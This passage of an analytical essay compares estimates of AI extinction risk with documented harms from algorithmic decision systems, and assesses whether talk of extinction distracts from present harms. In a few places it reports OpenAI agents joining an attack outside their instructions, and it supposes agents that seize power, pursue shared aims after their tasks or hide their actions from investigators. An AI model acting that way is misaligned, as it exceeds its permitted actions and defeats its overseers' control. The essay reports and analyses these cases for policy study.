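Suppose a health ministry can spend $50 million either on better sepsis alarms, which will save 2,000 lives, or on research into controlling AI agents. The research is the better choice if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 4 million. Lowering the chance by one in 10,000 would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, while lowering it by one in 100 million would prevent only 80. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. The research could even raise the chance, if it gave a company the confidence to build a system it would otherwise not have built.

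Some experts have guessed how much precautions would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts each rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent if nobody took new precautions, and about 12 percent if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They expected the same efforts to lower the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent.

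These figures can't go straight into the formula. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different precautions. Neil Thompson, who worked on the study, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable.

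The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. If they are right, an expected-value calculation could favour work on data-processing harms too. But their estimates could be too high if people asked for a percentage rarely give one below five.

### Where the estimates come from

The best-known survey figure for extinction comes from "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome occurring because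 people couldn't control AI, and its median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these answers are not precise measurements.

Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, though most groups responded at similar rates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many of the questions took the view of people who already believed in the danger. The survey is also three years old, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Still, the 2023 answers show that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers well before the recent resignations.

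Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey, in which University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. Karanam uses this result to counter headlines about extinction, but it gives no more support to putting data-processing harms first, since bias came up in only 4.5 percent of answers and privacy in 4 percent. The most common worry, at 10.6 percent, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others. A researcher could also think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fake news.

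The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. But "very plausible" is not a probability, and a major risk need not be extinction. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it.

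Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is a personal judgement. A 10 percent chance that all 8 billion people die comes to 800 million expected deaths. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. MyJoyOnline reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", so the estimate is mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

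Other well-known estimates measure different things. Amodei's 25 percent, for example, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could be much less severe than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people define "doom" differently. An average of such numbers would not be the probability of any particular outcome.

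### How much a guess is worth

Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and argues that adding a percentage only makes a prediction look mathematical. Hinton partly agrees. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling the BBC in September that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", though he thought 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a figure like 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. The public hears it more as passengers would hear the same odds from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

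There is good evidence that estimates of extinction risk are unstable. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For 8 billion people, the first estimate implies 400 million expected deaths and the second implies about 530.

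*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a smaller shift at Harvard. Soares, who leads an institute that warns of extinction, gave a 13-minute talk, and Kestin then put objections to him. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the median estimate of existential risk if AI development went largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to 70 percent. Respondents chose from broad bands, which exaggerates the change in the median, and the mean rose by only about 6 points. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the 10 self-described experts did. It is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument, but estimates that change this easily are a weak basis for budget decisions.

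Forecasts can also be too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

The philosopher Huw Price replies that decisions about safety nearly always rely on rough probabilities. His main example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put it at about one in 100. Neither figure came from a large statistical trial, but the engineers were much closer, since the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.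 Other engineers, at the supplier Thiokol, had warned against the launch. Price acknowledges that they had an advantage over today's AI researchers because they had designed the system that failed.

I would not rank two programmes by multiplying guesses like these.

Not knowing whether a risk is 0.1 or 10 percent is no reason to treat it as zero.

### Low bars and tiny chances

Price holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose engineers investigate any hazard with an expected loss of at least one life. They would investigate a failure that would kill seven astronauts if its chance were at least one in seven, and a failure that would kill 8 billion people if its chance were at least one in 8 billion.

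At that point the principle starts to look absurd, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. If you give the promise even a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Anyone can win this sort of argument by promising a larger number. Opposite claims are just as easy to invent, such as that only superintelligence could cure a future plague, and there is no good way to compare them.

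Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the surveys, but the reply depends on estimates that critics call guesses. Anyone who cuts those estimates drastically to allow for bias will find the mugging objection harder to answer. The argument works best for an uncertain but credible risk whose mechanism people can examine, as they can with loss of control.

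Price also argues that those who want to set the risk aside should bear the burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The comparison supports Price's call for serious inquiry, since an investigation, like a heart test, is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. But it also suggests that a government should need stronger evidence before it restricts people's freedom.

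### Claims that don't add up

Another objection would remain even if everyone knew the probabilities. Suppose a welfare office has wrongly taken $5,000 from a family. Spending the money on research that saves several lives in expectation might do more good than returning it, but the office owes it to the family and can't settle that debt by doing good elsewhere. People who received unlawful Robodebt demands had this kind of claim. Müller and Spielkamp object on similar grounds to letting extinction outweigh every present violation of human rights.

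This argument is strong when an institution has wronged someone, but it helps much less in deciding how to spend a new research budget, which the office doesn't owe to anyone in particular.

People who might die in a catastrophe have claims as well. If Hubinger is right, each person alive faces at least a one-in-ten chance that somebody else's project will kill them within a decade. Each of them has a serious complaint, even if the complaints are not added together. If the chance is one in a million, no individual has much to complain about, although the expected deaths still come to 8,000. Someone who refuses to add up claims therefore has a reason to disregard tiny probabilities, but no such reason to disregard a probability as high as Hubinger's.

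### Waiting for proof

Australia was able to hold a royal commission after Robodebt, but human extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. Some data-processing harms are also irreversible for the person concerned, as when Omega Young died the day before her appeal succeeded, but other people survive and can change the rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change, but that there was "no guarantee" of having as long for AI.

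Waiting for some evidence is more defensible than waiting for proof. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the view that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that kill everyone, and that people will learn from this. They compare relying on this to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is in flames. Their survey is not neutral, since it sorts sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides, because OpenAI tightened its precautions afterwards but had missed the significance of earlier signs of trouble.

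Precautions can do lasting damage too. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and argues that new laws should be limited in scope and reversible. A long delay could also postpone cures for diseases, a concern for Bostrom, who now calls superintelligence "the big unlock" for humanity's future. While the evidence remains limited, these harms are a reason to prefer measures that a government can undo, such as a temporary pause or a law with an expiry date.

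### What would change people's minds

In September 2026, members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that informs the United Nations, met the press in New York. When AFP asked about Coxon's warnings, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. At the same event, the journalist Maria Ressa complained that people had long treated AI risk as either killer robots or nothing much.

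Bengio's distinction is useful for both worries. Investigators know that OpenAI's agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their instructions, but it is an extrapolation to say that more capable agents would seize power and keep it. Researchers know that Medicare's AI-assisted reviews reduced the number of treatments, but they don't know how many patients needed the treatments they missed.

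People who put loss of control first should worry less if more capable models follow their instructions even when disobeying would benefit them, in tests they can't recognise as tests. They should also worry less if AI-run research stalls on the work that Kwa expects to become a bottleneck, or if companies reliably catch hidden operations that testers plant on their computers.

People who put present harms first should worry more about loss of control if agents pursue a shared aim after their tasks have ended, or hide their actions from human investigators. If agents succeeded at open-ended research in trials like those Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat, that would also count against putting present harms first. Some who hold that position may not have encountered the arguments about loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts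 had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

Other evidence could change priorities without changing anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. A study that counted the patients who died after an insurer's software cut short their care would show the scale of the documented harm as well as its cause. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI's tests of a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions measured how much one precaution reduces one kind of bad behaviour, which is still far from measuring how much it reduces the chance of extinction.

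## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction risk takes attention and resources from harms AI does now. It concerns the effects of the talk, so whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the warnings are accurate. For example, someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think people talk about it too much.

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, *Nature* published a well-known editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a small group of similar people, mostly executives and technologists, dominate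 the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Price argues that very bad outcomes deserve attention even when they are unlikely, and he called the editorial's dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He saw no sign that the editors had expertise to match that of the scientists they were dismissing. He also thought that limited money was a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together. These points are a good reply to anyone who calls the risk of extinction imaginary, but they don't show that the editorial was wrong about the effects of talking about it.

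The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms returned in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) made it, citing job losses and environmental damage from data centers. Neither is a data-processing harm, so even a complaint about distraction can overlook the claimant whose benefit has stopped. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) comes closer to that claimant's problem. It calls the extinction thesis mainly an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

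These critics could mean that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, leads journalists and foundations to neglect them, or leads legislators to write the wrong laws. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues wrote it out formally, with two premises, to test it.

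1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist later.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

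Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT had just come out, and its success can explain both the investment and the spread of worry about extinction. More money for AI could also pay for work on its present faults.

AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that wealth and existing power explain this prominence better than talk of extinction does. The comparison shows that executives can gain influence without such talk, but it may still have given AI executives extra help in 2023.

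The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's head, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. But a company that apologises for an embarrassing product may still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators. Birhane and colleagues' count of news reports is more useful, because it suggests that fear is not companies' usual argument against regulation.

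In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Both examples are now old, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to the others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer who worries about bias may spend money on removing prejudiced text from the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless. Overall, they find the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported".

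Swoboda and colleagues seem broadly right about the evidence, but they have made the argument too easy to refute. Its first premise combines four effects, so disproving any one of them makes the premise false. A critic of extinction talk needs only one real and large effect to make the case. And where Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk had an effect, they have not shown that it had none. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers should know this, though they can check the reasoning for themselves.

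### What happens when people read about extinction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

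In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect participants' answers.

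Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing a problem, how likely the problem was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table lists every change in those ratings that Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read about extinction.

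| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
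| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few are likely to fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

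Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is what the distraction argument predicts but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi could not reproduce the fall in their third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The rating rose slightly instead. Based on calculations from the published figures, the true change among those participants was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. But half the people in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the third would have missed any difference in how British readers react.

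People in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. These answers are evidence against the idea that films about killer robots have made the public forget about bias and job losses.

The experiments still can't settle the wider question. Reading five headlines once is very different from living through a month in which Coxon's warning is on every news programme. A more basic limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi had to ask people whether they still cared about biased software, and asking reminded them of the problem. A person might rate discrimination as highly as ever when asked, but never think of it otherwise because the news no longer mentions it.

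In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The small increases in the table fit the claim in the essay's title, but most of them could be due to chance.

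People who campaign about AI have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A campaigner seeking public support for a law on superintelligence might do better by starting with risks to children.

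### What the news has covered

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT and the burst of extinction warnings in 2023. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk from AI and sorted them by subject.

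Only 7.2 percent of these articles covered existential risks, a category that included loss of control. Privacy appeared in 13.6 percent, discrimination in 13.0 percent, and economic risks such as job losses in about a quarter. Right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). The counts are approximate. The researchers checked 1,060 summaries and found that the model had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category, and many paywalled articles were missing. But the errors would have to be very lopsided to reverse the order of the categories.

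In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team looked more closely at six countries, using a different list of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were again the most common subject. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users.

These figures make it hard to argue that extinction displaced all other topics in coverage from those years. They are less useful for detecting gradual change, because a single total for almost three years can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer as stories about extinction became more common.

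Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, followed one newspaper for longer, searching 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Their share rose about 25-fold, from 0.31 percent to 7.70 percent. Attention to AI's dangers therefore grew, so one danger could gain coverage without another losing it, although the extra articles presumably displaced other news.

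Shen then used software to find recurring themes in the articles and matched them to seven standard kinds of AI risk. Privacy, misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm each had enough coverage to form a daily series. Coverage was too sparse for discrimination and for the safety and failures of AI systems, the category closest to loss of control. The Journal's readers therefore saw no regular coverage of either biased scores or machines escaping control. The Journal serves investors, so other newspapers may differ.

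Some evidence suggests that discrimination is getting less attention. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI causing harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the database had recorded more incidents in 2025 by October than in all of 2024, but that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Before 2023, the systems cited most often in the database included face recognition, self-driving cars and content moderation software. Since then, incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those three combined, and reports of malicious use, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022.

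If something pushed discrimination out of the news, the most obvious candidate is another present harm. A faked video of a celebrity is easier to report on than a scoring system whose effects appear only in a spreadsheet. Simon Mylius, a researcher who helped build the tool that sorted the reports, told Booth that privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm. The database is a limited test of the distraction argument, though. It records events, so extinction can't appear in it, and a fall in reports could mean fewer incidents or fewer journalists looking for them. The sorting tool also has not yet been fully validated.

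The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor, which listed nearly 19,000 incidents and hazards by November 2026. Its staff observe that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the other AI news evidently has nothing to do with harm, such as stories about new products and share prices. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD sorted incidents into 14 themes and found that some were gaining a larger share of incident coverage while others were losing share.

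None of these counts measures how much journalists wrote about extinction in autumn 2026. The L.A. Times columnist thought almost every news site and cable programme had taken up the story. That is one writer's impression, but coverage had clearly changed since the years that Allaham and colleagues studied.

### Where the money went

Swoboda and colleagues cite early evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. Searches for "algorithmic bias", for example, were more common after the spring of 2023 than before. Copyright was a possible exception, because searches for it rose overall but tended to be lower than expected when interest in extinction was high.

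The grants support the same conclusion. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave the institute another $1.1 million over two. That same month, Ford gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, far more than it had given the group before. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on society, with an emphasis on present harms.

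Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of the awards made in August 2023 may reflect what officials thought before the warnings. The figures are also too old to show how foundations responded to the resignations and incidents of 2026.

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp complain instead that work on long-term risk receives far too large a share of the funding. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. If their figure is right, one funder has given more to alignment than the ten foundations together promised for present harms.

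But a large imbalance does not prove displacement. Suppose a donor who made a fortune in software gives $10 million to alignment research. The gift takes money from audits of welfare software only if the donor would otherwise have paid for those audits, rather than buying mosquito nets or keeping the money. Open Philanthropy's donors were interested in catastrophic risks well before 2023, which makes it more likely that much of their money would not have gone to such audits anyway. Displacement is more plausible within a fixed budget. Loi and colleagues reasonably argue that when existential risk takes up much of the money for alignment, researchers may neglect nearer problems, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

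Money can also buy access. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This may well have given people worried about catastrophe a better hearing than groups that couldn't afford to pay congressional staff. But the forums included sessions on work, elections and privacy as well as one on doomsday scenarios.

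### Whether the laws have competed

If the two worries compete for attention, the competition should be visible in legislation, because a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. Laws on data-processing harms are generally older than those on extinction risk. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises, but the person can usually ask a human to review the decision.

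The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because the rule may not apply if a clerk approves every suggestion the software makes. In December 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Protection against data-processing harm thus grew in the same year that warnings of extinction reached world leaders. Britain, which inherited the regulation, loosened it in 2025 to allow automated decisions in more circumstances, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Its government defended the change as good for growth and innovation.

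The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both present harms and loss of control. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that helps decide who gets welfare or credit, and many tools for police, border officials and courts. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice for those developers lists loss of control among these risks.

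The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, dealt mainly with risky uses of AI. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared and kept the list of risky uses, so the law covers the newer worry without dropping the older one. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect European AI companies.

The Act's timetable looks worse for people worried about present harms. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, while most duties for high-risk systems were not due until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing. It did so on the grounds that technical standards were not ready and companies needed simpler rules, though a benefits claimant might reasonably feel that the EU had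 put superintelligence first. Businesses had lobbied for delay because of cost, which would have concerned them even without any talk of extinction.

American states have also passed both kinds of law. Colorado's 2024 act requires developers and users of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He argued in the order that such laws hold back American companies, and he singled out Colorado's, which he said could force AI models to produce false results.

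California looks like the clearest case of catastrophic risks drawing attention from present harms, if one considers only two of the governor's decisions. In September 2025 Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers.

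A year earlier he had done nearly the reverse, signing the deepfake bills and vetoing the one on catastrophic risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected to that bill partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Politicians can therefore also cite the dangers of ordinary software as a reason not to regulate the most advanced kind. In both years, he said the bill he vetoed was too burdensome or too broad for business. Concern for companies seems to explain his record better than a preference for one kind of harm.

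Booth notes that both laws on advanced models, the AI Act and SB 53, also require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Small harms that matter mainly because there are thousands of them could easily go unreported.

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This would have threatened both Colorado's rules on discrimination and California's on catastrophe. Groups focused on present harms and groups focused on catastrophe both campaigned against the proposal, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

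The name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company heads signed on 29 September 2026, is much broader than its contents justify. An accompanying executive order told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general, which on paper includes the software that scores a benefits claim. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The makers of COMPAS, nH Predict and Epic's sepsis alarm are not among the six, and an auditor at OpenAI would have no reason to look at a county jail's risk scores. The accord was never legally binding. Its name also creates a risk that when a claimant complains about an algorithm, an official will point to a national policy on "Super Intelligence" that doesn't cover it.

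Britain's proposal is also mainly about control. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in charge of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. His "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight could help someone who has lost child benefit because of a computer match, but only if governments apply it to their own offices.

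Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. If that bill would have covered welfare and police software, people affected by such software may now have to wait for an agreement about superintelligence. That would be a drawback, but Britain had been putting off an AI bill since 2024, well before Burnham's warning, so the compact at most gives it another reason to delay.

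### What displacement would look like

To demonstrate displacement, someone would have to show that talk of extinction diverted something specific that would have helped with present harms, such as a bill, a grant or an inspector's time. It would count if the Department for Work and Pensions cancelled an audit of its Universal Credit model because of such talk and sent the auditors to test advanced AI for signs of rebellion. It doesn't count if a politician mentions extinction in a speech and does nothing about welfare software, unless there is reason to think the politician would otherwise have acted.

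One British decision comes fairly close to showing that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with skilled staff turned away from bias, one of the main data-processing harms. But the government justified the change on security grounds, citing cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. It is difficult to say how much earlier warnings about extinction influenced the decision.

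A similar change in the United States affected both camps. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to researchers working with the government's AI safety institute had dropped references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness."

Nobody has yet shown that talk of extinction displaced work on present harms on a large scale. In the cases with a documented cause, the usual causes are the cost to business, competition with other countries and, in the news, attention to more vivid present harms. Nature's worry about a race between countries fits some of these cases, because politicians now cite the race when they resist rules. But a government can want to win that race for economic or military reasons without believing that AI could kill everyone.

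Smaller losses probably happen. An editor with one free page may choose Coxon over a story about food stamps, and a minister's adviser may read a report on loss of control instead of one on benefit reviews. Such choices rarely leave a record, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against them than it would be against something as public as a cancelled bill.

Researchers could look for these losses indirectly. Coxon's posts drew huge attention overnight, and their timing was unrelated to welfare or policing policy. Researchers could count news stories, parliamentary questions and grant announcements about those subjects in the months before and after the posts, then compare the counts with the same months in earlier years. The Hugging Face disclosures in July and the companies' calls for slower development in September would complicate the comparison. But if the counts fell sharply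 after 8 September and stayed down, and no other event could explain the drop, there would be much stronger evidence for the distraction argument.

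## What the robot picture and the data picture each leave out

Even if talk of extinction doesn't stop people caring about present harms, how they picture AI can affect which dangers they think of. The most common picture is the humanoid robot. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 review by the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, warned that an emphasis on humanoid robots and implausible AI could "overshadow issues that are already creating challenges today", including biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure.

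It traces the robot picture partly to the needs of storytelling. Films need actors, and imagined machines usually do people's work, so writers give them human bodies. Newspapers in a hurry then use a familiar image, which in Britain was often the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. Data-processing harms, such as those caused by a badly chosen target variable, are much harder to illustrate.

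The review was based on four workshops with more than 150 experts. The workshops did not measure whether robot images crowd out other concerns, and Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments found little sign that headlines about extinction have that effect. Some participants thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped by pushing engineers to take safety seriously. The review suggested that human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all, which made stories about powerful machines easier to dismiss in 2018 than they are now.

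### What people say they fear

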